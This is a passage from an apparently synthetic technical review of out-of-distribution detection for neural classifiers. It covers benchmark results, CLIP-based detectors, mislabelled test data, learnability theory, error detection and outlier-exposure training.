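If the network hasn't learned the distinguishing feature, changing what it learns should help more than changing the score. This fits a result from OpenOOD, in which Zhang and colleagues combined ASH with AugMix, a training method that shows the network randomly distorted copies of its training images. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 78.2% with ASH on an ordinary ResNet-50 to 82.2% with AugMix added, while far-OOD AUROC rose by only 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that varied training images make the network rely more on features tied to an image's meaning.

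Pretraining can have a larger effect. Fort and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100, and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution. The last two columns give the AUROC.

| Network | Labels in pretraining? | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ResNet (BiT R50x1) | Yes | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
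| Larger ResNet (BiT R101x3) | Yes | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| ViT | Yes | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ViT, further training stopped early | Yes | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| ViT | No | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

A hybrid of a ResNet and a ViT did best, at 96.2%, 11 points above the previous record. Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves and estimate human performance at 96%, though their version was easier because they had to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes instead of remembering the hundred familiar ones.

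The last two rows of the table compare networks with similar accuracy and show that labels in the pretraining data added about four points. ImageNet-21K has labelled photographs of airplanes, trucks, cats and other things that CIFAR-10 contains, so the network had already learned to recognise these classes even though they were new to the CIFAR-100 task. I expect a smaller benefit for inputs that are also missing from the pretraining data. Even without labels, the ViT beat the previous record of 85%.

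Transformers don't seem to have an advantage without the extra data. Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference between a ResNet-50 and two transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K. But DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on a large set of unlabelled images, beat an ordinary ViT of the same size on both near-OOD and far-OOD images when they trained just an output layer on top of it. Pretraining isn't always enough, since the smaller ResNet in the table scored below 82% despite being trained on the same labelled images as the ViT.

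Pretraining also helped with data other than images. On the DNA benchmark, where the task is to spot unknown bacteria, Fort and colleagues raised the AUROC from 66% to 77% with a transformer pretrained on unlabelled sequences. At 77%, the detector still ranks a sequence from a known bacterium and one from an unknown bacterium in the wrong order almost a quarter of the time.

### Where near-OOD detection stands in late 2026

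Near-OOD results on the ImageNet-1K benchmark have improved only slightly since OpenOOD v1.5. Shin and Kim tested 18 detectors on three standard networks, and the best near-OOD AUROC was 80.1% for a detector alone and 81.6% with their method added. AugMix combined with ASH had already reached 82.2%.

Vision-language models such as CLIP offer another approach, which uses written names. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, compare several detectors based on CLIP:

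| What the detector uses | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the known classes (MCM) | 60.1% | 84.8% |
| Also a fixed list of other names (NegLabel) | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| Also names learned from the incoming images (TINS) | 82.7% | 96.9% |

MCM applies a softmax to the similarities between the image and the known class names, and uses the largest probability as its score. It does much worse on near-OOD images than MSP with an ordinary ResNet-50, so providing the class names is not enough to detect near-OOD inputs reliably.

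NegLabel adds thousands of names from a dictionary. If $P$ is the total exponentiated similarity to the known names and $N$ the total for the added ones, the score is

$$S = \frac{P}{P + N}$$

Suppose a photograph of a fox gives $P = 50$. If "fox" is on the added list, $N$ might be 60 and the score 0.45. If the list has only words like "bulldozer" and "teapot", $N$ might be 5 and the score 0.91. NegLabel chooses words unlike the known class names so that familiar images don't match them. It is therefore likely to leave out "fox", which is probably one reason why near-OOD detection lags behind far-OOD detection.

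TINS is designed to fill such gaps during use. When an image scores below 0.3, TINS learns an artificial word that matches the image, checks that the word isn't too close to the known classes, and adds it to the list. Its near-OOD AUROC is the highest in the table, but its FPR@95 is still 57.9% on near-OOD images, against 13.0% on far-OOD images. A fox that scores 0.91 is above the threshold, so it would never trigger the learning step. The method also helps only if similar unfamiliar images keep arriving, and it can't help detect the first one.

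A good list of class names makes a large difference to near-OOD detection. When Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of both the CIFAR-100 and the CIFAR-10 classes, it separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 94.8%. InterNeg, a method from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) that has to choose its own negative names, reached 84.2% on the same pair. The two studies differ in other ways, but the direction of the gap makes sense, because the names of the unknown classes give the detector much of the information it needs.

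In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model that accepts images to suggest names of possible outliers. For near-OOD detection, they showed it a typical image of each known class. The same prompt worked badly for far-OOD detection because the suggestions stayed too close to the known classes, so they had to generate pictures of unrelated things and show the model those instead.

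CLIP also classifies familiar images less accurately than conventional classifiers do, so a user who switches to it for its near-OOD detection would misclassify more of them. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists accuracies of 66% to 68% for the CLIP-based methods and 76% to 82% for conventional classifiers.

Larger pretrained classifiers do much better on some near-OOD images, but not on the hardest ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found 655 images in ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but was labeled "electric ray". They tested these images on eight classifiers, with 21 detectors each, and on vision-language models. No combination had an FPR@95 below 51%. Among the eight conventional classifiers, the best result was 64.4%, from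 a network with seven billion parameters, compared with 80.2% for a ResNet-50.

EVA02-L, one of the large classifiers, had an FPR@95 3.8 times as high on these images as on NINCO. This implies an FPR@95 of roughly 20% or less on NINCO, compared with 60.9% for InterNeg. The comparison somewhat favors EVA02-L because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked its best detector separately for each test set, but it still suggests that the classifier now matters more than the choice of score.

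The 655 images are unusual near-OOD inputs. They were in ImageNet because the people who checked its labels had mistaken them for members of a known class. They also come from the same collection process as the familiar images, so a detector can't use differences in photographic style to identify them.

### Errors in the test data

Near-OOD test sets are difficult to build, because images of similar classes often contain known objects. Yang, Wang and colleagues removed 2,502 of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet test images from the CIFAR-100 benchmark for this reason. If they had left them in, even a perfect detector would have appeared to fail. It would rank the truly unfamiliar images correctly every time, and the mislabelled quarter only half the time, for an AUROC of

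$$0.75 \times 100\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 87.5\%$$

The problem also affected widely used ImageNet tests. Balachandran cites a 2023 study in which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, who created NINCO, found that more than half of the images in some popular OOD sets showed objects from known classes.

Careful annotators make these mistakes too. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any ImageNet class. The project's annotators had marked 474 of them as definitely belonging to none, but the reviewers found that 197 of these (42%) contained an object from an ImageNet class. The reviewers could not settle on a label for 980 of the 2,597 images.

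Balachandran describes the opposite error, in which the training data contain the supposedly unknown class. In a test on scanned documents that treated memos as OOD, one detector got an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. But the classifier's training data and the detector's reference data both included memos, so the detector correctly rated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the same detector scored 0.911, and the AUROC for plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

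This mistake is easy to make because relabelling an existing class as unknown is a convenient way to create a hard test. Balachandran proposes treating a test as suspect when a linear classifier trained on labelled examples separates the "unknown" class almost perfectly but ordinary detectors score below 0.65. In a controlled trial, this pattern appeared in 18 of 20 tests with deliberate leaks and in one of 32 clean tests. It appeared in only one of 24 standard image comparisons, for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. That comparison had no leak, but it is unusually hard because the broad CIFAR-10 categories overlap with the narrower CIFAR-100 ones. Leaks of this kind therefore probably don't explain the near-OOD results on standard benchmarks, though they could easily spoil a test built for a particular application.

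A third error makes detectors look too good. Some detectors are fitted on examples of unfamiliar images, and researchers usually test them on other images from the same dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared this practice with fitting on several OOD datasets and testing on one that the detector had never seen. For a linear detector on the network's features, they measured these AUROCs:

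| Training set | Tested on a dataset used for fitting | Tested on a new dataset | Their detector without any fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

Most of the apparent gain came from learning to recognise a particular dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the unfitted one when the unfamiliar images came from a different dataset. Tuning a single number on a separate validation dataset, as OpenOOD does, did not inflate the gain in this way.

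### Familiar things in an unfamiliar style

The standard benchmarks use ordinary photographs as their familiar images, so a detector can do well by flagging anything that looks different. In the *full-spectrum* test, Zhang and colleagues add familiar objects with a changed appearance and count them as in-distribution. The additions are ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs). The unfamiliar images stay the same. These are the AUROCs on ImageNet-1K for MSP and two other detectors, GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE, which compares features with a stored pattern for the predicted class:

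| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

MSP does worse on the added images than the averages show. The test set has about 50,000 added images and 45,000 ordinary ones, so for the overall near-OOD AUROC to fall from 76.0% to 60.8%, the AUROC for the added images alone must be about 47%. MSP therefore assigns slightly lower confidence, on average, to a drawing of a dog than to a photograph of an animal that was not in the training data. Against far-OOD images, the AUROC for the added images is about 61%.

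Zhang and colleagues regard flagging these images as a failure, partly because a system that rejects them can't use its ability to classify them. That ability is limited in this network. Its accuracy falls from 76.2% on ordinary images to 54.4% on the enlarged set, which implies that it classifies only about 35% of the added images correctly. Low confidence is appropriate for most of the others. Flagging them is useful if the system passes flagged inputs to a person, but would cause many false alarms if the system is meant to report new kinds of object.

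Two approaches reduced the drop in performance. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups and uses both the groups and the classes, had the smallest drop on near-OOD images, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training with AugMix and scoring with SHE gave the highest full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC, 69.7%, which is still lower than plain MSP's on the standard test.

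## Do these detectors measure the wrong quantity?

Strictly speaking, they do, because none of the scores computed from an ordinary classifier estimates the probability that an input came from a different distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude that the approach is flawed and has no easy fix. Their experiments show that a classifier can lack the information needed to recognise an unfamiliar input, and theoretical results show that no detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar input. But their conclusion is too strong as a judgment of how useful the scores are in practice. The scores often correlate fairly well with that probability, especially after broad pretraining, and someone who mainly wants to catch wrong answers needs a different quantity anyway.

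### What a detector would have to estimate

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of incoming inputs is out-of-distribution. If familiar inputs have density $p_{\text{in}}$ and unfamiliar ones have density $p_{\text{out}}$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input $x$ is unfamiliar:

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi \, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi \, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

If a photograph is ten times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, and 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the probability that it is unfamiliar is about 9%. The ratio of the two densities determines how the inputs should be ranked. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend this ratio as the principled basis for detection.

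A cat-and-dog classifier has no estimate of $p_{\text{out}}$. Its confidence reflects how clearly one known label beats the other, and a feature distance reflects how unusual the activations are. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that an airplane can get a confident "dog" prediction if it has a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats, even though it looks like neither. Training only rewards the network for telling cats from dogs, not for learning what sets airplanes apart from both.

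### Features that the classifier never learned

Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then tested it on images of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Almost any feature of a furry animal distinguishes a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network didn't need to learn how cats differ from dogs. This is a deliberately hard case, and a classifier with more animal classes would have needed finer features.

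To test the extent to which larger networks have the same problem, the researchers trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on each network's features for both ImageNet images and images from an OOD dataset. They then measured its AUROC on held-out images. A real detector doesn't get labelled examples of the inputs it has to find, so the oracle shows roughly how well a detector could separate the two groups using these features if it had such examples. The researchers attribute the remaining error, 100% minus the oracle's AUROC, to features that are the same for both groups.

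One of the OOD datasets was ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from ImageNet-21K whose classes don't overlap with the 1,000 familiar ones. Even with the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2, the oracle's error on this dataset was more than 5%. Li, Lu and colleagues say that no detection method could reduce this error. That seems slightly too strong, because their oracle is limited to a linear boundary through the last layer's features. A curved boundary, or features from earlier layers, might separate some of the remaining images.

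Detectors also fail to use much of the information that the features do contain. The researchers limited Mahalanobis distance to between 32 and 256 directions in feature space, chosen using the OOD images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions depended on the OOD dataset. For one transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only familiar data, improved detection little or not at all on the transformers.

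Describing the familiar data more accurately doesn't necessarily improve detection either. Li, Lu and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The underlying Gaussian model fitted the ImageNet features worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. A mechanism found by Balachandran could explain this. Dividing by the familiar variance shrinks differences in the directions where familiar features vary most, and those may be the directions that distinguish the unfamiliar inputs, as they were in the earlier comparison of CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10.

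### Ambiguous familiar inputs and clear unfamiliar ones

Confidence drops on familiar inputs with several plausible labels, such as a dog that could be either of two breeds, the example that motivated the maximum logit. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, and human annotators have recorded which ones. Li, Lu and colleagues found that the classifiers were much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones. Scores based on the logits distinguished these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

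The opposite failure occurs when an unfamiliar input strongly resembles one known class. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs "truck" with about the same confidence as real trucks. ImageNet classifiers were similarly confident on images of striped patterns from the Textures dataset, and every logit-based score did about as well as guessing at detecting them.

They also tested 14 ImageNet models on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for maximum logit, entropy and the energy score, so all four accepted most of the unfamiliar images. But the results varied widely between models. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 83% of the images with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model.

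The researchers found a similar pattern in text with BART, a language model trained on the MultiNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96% accurate on familiar examples. At the same kind of threshold, detectors using the logit-based scores accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and well over 80% of those from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

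The SNLI result is weak evidence of a failure. SNLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI and differs mainly in what the sentences are about, so the shift is covariate, and BART may well answer most of the examples correctly. If so, a user would want the detector to accept them, as with the weblogs in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment. QNLI is a better test because it involves a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

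Combining confidence and feature distance would help if they failed on different inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues put MSP and Mahalanobis distance on the same scale and added them. The sum did better than either score alone for some models on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. When a model gives an image of a dog the features of a cat, it also gives it the logits of a cat, so both scores fail.

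### Why model uncertainty shrinks as familiar data grows

Disagreement between plausible models seems closer to what a detector needs, because it reflects what the training data leave undetermined. Li, Lu and colleagues object that this disagreement is still about which known label to choose, and that it shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data, the model would have almost no uncertainty about its weights, so plausible models would barely disagree about any input, even though foxes would still be unfamiliar.

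The formula that Kristiadi and colleagues use to average over uncertain weights shows the effect. In a hypothetical example, the trained weights give a dog and a fox the same logit of 4 for "dog" over "cat". The logit's variance is 16 times as large for the fox because fewer training images resemble it. Both variances are inversely proportional to the number of training images.

| Training images | Variance for the fox | Confidence on the dog | Confidence on the fox |
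|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 96.7% | 81.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 98.2% | 98.0% |

The fox stands out with 100 images, but with 10,000 the difference is 0.2 points, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues observed the same trend when they fitted an uncertain last layer to a ResNet-18's features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single network.

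This argument is less conclusive for whole networks than for a last layer. Familiar data can only reduce uncertainty about weights that affect the output on familiar inputs. If a feature is always zero on cats and dogs but active on airplanes, no amount of cat and dog data will determine its weight. Large networks that fit the familiar data equally well can also behave differently elsewhere, so the predictions of an ensemble's members may continue to differ on airplanes. More familiar data is guaranteed to eliminate uncertainty about an unfamiliar input only if the data also determine the model's output on that input, as they may for foxes.

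### When is detection possible at all?

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), ask what any method could achieve with familiar examples alone. They consider a collection of situations, each with a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar one and the share of inputs that come from each. Detection is *learnable* for that collection if, as the number of familiar examples grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that its type of classifier could reach. The same rate of improvement has to hold for every situation.

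If the collection contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any useful type of classifier. The main obstacle is overlap, meaning inputs that either distribution could produce. Suppose that 20% of dog photographs and 20% of fox photographs fall in a region where the two are equally common and can't be told apart. Accepting that region means accepting 20% of the foxes, and rejecting it means rejecting 20% of the dogs:

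| Share of foxes among the inputs | Error if the region is accepted | Error if the region is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |

The training photographs show only dogs, so they are the same in both rows. The learner therefore has to pick the same rule for both, and that rule will be far from the best one in at least one row.

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of foxes, but switching to it doesn't remove the problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC. The best ranking orders inputs by the ratio of their densities under the familiar and unfamiliar distributions, so it changes with the unfamiliar distribution, which the learner has never seen.

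Fang and colleagues prove that even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable for fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, since there are $256^{3072}$ possible CIFAR images. But if any image outside the training set might be out-of-distribution, the learner can safely accept only the exact images it was trained on, and no training set could include a useful share of the possible images.

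They also identify cases where detection is learnable. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, learnability depends on a condition they call compatibility. Compatibility means that, for each familiar distribution, a single rule is nearly the best possible both on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. For the cat-and-dog classifier, one rule would have to work for foxes, airplanes and whatever else might turn up.

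Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach somewhat more hopeful results by relaxing the definition. Their learner may keep collecting familiar examples until it has enough, without anyone being able to say beforehand how many that will be. They still find that a lack of overlap is insufficient, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, but several additional assumptions make detection possible:

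| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable with enough examples? | Can one know the number in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates the two groups | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs span a limited range |
| The density of either group changes only gradually | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs span a limited range |
| The familiar inputs have a density and fill a convex region | Yes | No |

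The second row corresponds to nearest-neighbour detection. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance $\tau$ from familiar ones, anything within $\tau$ of a training example must be familiar, so the learner accepts those inputs and rejects the rest. As the training set grows, the accepted region covers more of the familiar inputs and never includes an unfamiliar one. However, the learner can need an enormous number of examples. Halving each side of a 20-dimensional cube produces about a million smaller cubes, and the learner may need an example in almost every one that contains familiar inputs.

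These results fit the difference between far-OOD and near-OOD detection. Fang and colleagues define far-OOD by a minimum distance of this kind, and show that detection is then learnable with a suitable type of classifier. They suggest that some near-OOD tasks involve overlap and may therefore be unlearnable, but leave the question open.

The theory also supports part of the argument by Li, Lu and colleagues. Photographs of dogs and cats hardly ever coincide, but their features did in the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks. This counts as overlap for a detector that uses only those features, even though a person could easily tell the photographs apart. The choice of features therefore matters at least as much as the choice of score.

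### How much does broader pretraining fix?

Li, Lu and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. They compared 54 models on ImageNet-OOD and found that MSP's AUROC tended to rise with ImageNet accuracy. Among models above about 75% accuracy, the pretraining data mattered more. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better than others of similar accuracy, but the ImageNet-OOD images also come from ImageNet-21K, so much of this advantage probably came from having seen the supposedly unknown classes, as in the experiments by Fort and colleagues.

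For a deployed system, this may not matter. A network that learned what foxes look like during pretraining can use that knowledge to notice a fox that its current task doesn't cover, provided it keeps the relevant features when it is trained for the task. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace*, supervised training on images from a single domain compresses the features into the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses those that would reveal a change of domain. The paper's remedy is to train the classifier to reproduce some of the lost structure from a frozen DINOv2 model. The paper agrees with much of the diagnosis by Li, Lu and colleagues, but treats the problem as one that better training can reduce.

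Balachandran responds to their paper and finds the same gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors. Across 19 tests on seven datasets, the oracle, a linear classifier with labelled examples of both groups, had an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted only on familiar data matched it. The results on scanned documents show how large the gap can be. In each row, one type of document was missing from training.

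| Missing type | Mahalanobis distance | Classifier with labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | 93.7% | 98.5% |
| Form | 91.4% | 96.7% |
| Résumé | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Scientific paper | 86.2% | 95.9% |

The comparison is only approximate, because the labelled classifier used how the features responded when parts of the network were switched off, while Mahalanobis distance used the features themselves. Still, the detector ranked 86% to 94% of pairs correctly without any examples of the missing type, even though it measured the "wrong" quantity. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole approach is misconceived. But similar detectors did little better than guessing on the posts about Mac hardware, and someone with only familiar data would have trouble predicting which result to expect.

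### Catching wrong answers instead

Many users care more about whether an answer is right than about where the input came from. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a monitor should reject the inputs that a network gets wrong and accept the rest, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for this. It gives the example of CIFAR-10 photographs that are made increasingly bright. There is no obvious brightness at which they become out-of-distribution, but anyone with the labels can check when the network starts to misclassify them.

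Confidence is much better suited to detecting errors, because a familiar image with two plausible labels is more likely to be misclassified. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and reports that elaborate alternatives rarely beat MSP and similar scores at this task.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured the difference on a ResNet-18 that classified CIFAR-10 images with 93% accuracy. AUROC here measures how well a detector separates wrong answers from right ones.

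| Score | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|
| MSP | 92.3% |
| Entropy | 92.3% |
| Feature distance | 82.2% |
| All three combined | 88.1% |

Adding feature distance to the two confidence scores made them worse at finding errors and reduced how many answers the system could accept. Gogulapati set thresholds on 1,000 labelled images so that, with high statistical confidence, at most 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. The system then accepted its answers on 84.8% of the test images using entropy and 80.6% using the combination, and about 2% of accepted answers were wrong in both cases. The study used a single training run, only familiar images and a simpler distance than Mahalanobis, so it doesn't show that every feature distance is poor at finding errors.

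This reply doesn't excuse the classifier's high confidence on the fox, since "dog" is a wrong answer too. How much such cases matter depends on how common they are. Suppose a classifier gets 7% of familiar inputs wrong and receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of which belong to unknown classes. It makes about 690 mistakes on familiar inputs and 100 on unfamiliar ones, so a score that is good at detecting ordinary errors will catch most of the mistakes. If half the inputs belong to unknown classes, it makes 350 mistakes on familiar inputs and 5,000 on unfamiliar ones.

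A system can also use separate scores for the two tasks. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if an OOD score and a confidence score each pass their thresholds. As an example of why one score may not be enough, they trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another. This made the classifier better at recognizing handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but made its confidence score worse at ranking its errors below its correct answers.

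Their main measure picks the best pair of thresholds for each test. Two scores can therefore never do worse than one, since the second threshold can be set to accept everything, so the size of the improvement is more informative than whether there is one. Li, Sha and colleagues found that adding OOD scores to MSP helped substantially on far-OOD inputs but very little on near-OOD inputs.

A system with two scores may still fail to distinguish misclassified familiar images from OOD images. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Humblot-Renaux, 2024) describes this difficulty as an overlooked limitation of existing detectors. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* finds that, in classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, the two groups can overlap in both scores and features. The overlap does little harm if the system sends every rejected input to the same person. It matters more if a rejection is supposed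 to show that the classifier needs a new class, because many of the rejected images may be ordinary cats and dogs.

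## Does training on examples of the unknown solve the problem?

Training on examples of the unknown solves only part of the problem. It usually makes a classifier much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs that resemble the examples, and often at detecting others that differ plainly from the familiar data. It helps much less with inputs that resemble a known class, unless the examples included something similar. The network learns from the examples which differences matter, but only for the kinds of unfamiliar input that someone thought to collect.

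### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took trained classifiers and fine-tuned them on two kinds of input at once. One was the familiar data with its labels. The other was a large, miscellaneous set of *outliers*, on which the classifier had to spread its probability evenly over the classes. For a familiar input $x$ with label $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

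$$-\log p_y(x) \; - \; \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of $1/K$. If the cat-and-dog classifier calls a fox a dog with 95% confidence, the second term is $1.52\lambda$, compared with $0.69\lambda$ at 50% confidence. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. The detector is still MSP, but training has lowered the confidence it uses.

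For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. The average AUROC rose from 89% to 98% for CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 88% for CIFAR-100. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, it rose from 83% to 98%. On an even mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, the root-mean-square calibration error of a temperature-scaled CIFAR-10 classifier also fell, from 19 to 9 points.

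The averages hide large differences between test sets. The Places365 classifier in the table sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and its outliers came from ImageNet-22K, an image collection with about 22,000 classes.

| Classifier | Unfamiliar test images | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 91.8% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71.4% | 86.9% |
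| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Places365 | ImageNet objects | 63.0% | 86.5% |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5% | 63.1% |

The scene classifier learned to recognise that a photograph of an object isn't a scene, but it hardly improved at detecting new kinds of scene. Its training outliers were mostly objects, so training on them did little to help it distinguish unfamiliar scenes from the 365 familiar kinds.

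The results for the two CIFAR datasets are harder to interpret because both datasets come from Tiny Images, the source of the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the outliers, but other pictures of the same classes probably remained. These may have helped the CIFAR-10 classifier recognise CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar. They did not help the CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images, perhaps because the classes are so similar. The CIFAR-10 class "truck", for example, is not in CIFAR-100, but "pickup truck" is.

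### How similar were the outliers to the test images?

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues made sure that the training outliers and the test images had no classes in common. They compared outlier exposure with MSP on an ordinary network:

| Training set | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, outlier exposure | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
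| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The eight-point gain on CIFAR-100 is the largest in the table, and outlier exposure had the best near-OOD result of any method on that benchmark. But the outliers were images from 597 ImageNet classes, and one of the two near-OOD test sets was Tiny ImageNet, which contains other ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to this similarity. The other test set was CIFAR-10, on which the earlier study found almost no gain. If there was almost no gain on CIFAR-10 here either, the AUROC for Tiny ImageNet must have risen by about 16 points to produce the eight-point average.

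A network can learn to recognise such images without learning anything about their content, because pictures from the same dataset share a style of framing, lighting and resizing that differs from that of the familiar CIFAR images. According to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), OOD detectors tend to overfit the covariate shift between datasets, which makes their performance on other unknown inputs hard to guarantee. Lee and Kang's experiments, in which fitted detectors learned to recognise a particular dataset, support this.

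ImageNet-200 has no such shortcut. The familiar images come from 200 ImageNet classes and the outliers from the other 800, so the two groups differ mainly in what they show. Outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5 points on this benchmark and lowered far-OOD AUROC by about one point. The benchmarks also differ in image size and number of classes, so the missing shortcut may not fully explain the different results.

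The right outliers aren't enough either. Zhang and colleagues trained three other methods on the same 597 outlier classes for CIFAR-100, and their near-OOD AUROCs ranged from 77.1% to 81.0%, roughly the same as MSP without outliers. They did not test any of these methods on the full ImageNet-1K, because outliers that don't overlap with its test sets are hard to find and no method of this kind had been shown to work at that scale.

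### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues tried to avoid choosing an outlier dataset. Their first method, *CEDA* (confidence enhancing data augmentation), uses artificial noise. Half of the noise images are photographs with their pixels shuffled, and half have random pixel values. Both are then blurred, so that neighbouring pixels look alike, as they do in photographs. Each training batch is half familiar images and half noise, and the loss on a noise image $z$ is the logarithm of the classifier's confidence:

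$$\max_k \, \log p_k(z)$$

Minimising this has much the same effect as the second term of outlier exposure, because the largest probability can't fall below $1/K$.

The second method, *ACET* (adversarial confidence enhanced training), looks for the worst case around each noise image. On a scale from 0 to 1, it lets every pixel value change by up to 0.3, takes 40 small steps in whichever direction raises the classifier's confidence, and trains on the result $u$:

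$$\max_{\lVert u - z \rVert_\infty \le 0.3} \; \max_k \, \log p_k(u)$$

The table shows the mean confidence of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in each way. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 10%. "Altered noise" is noise changed to raise the classifier's confidence, using a longer search than the one used in training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
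| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Altered noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
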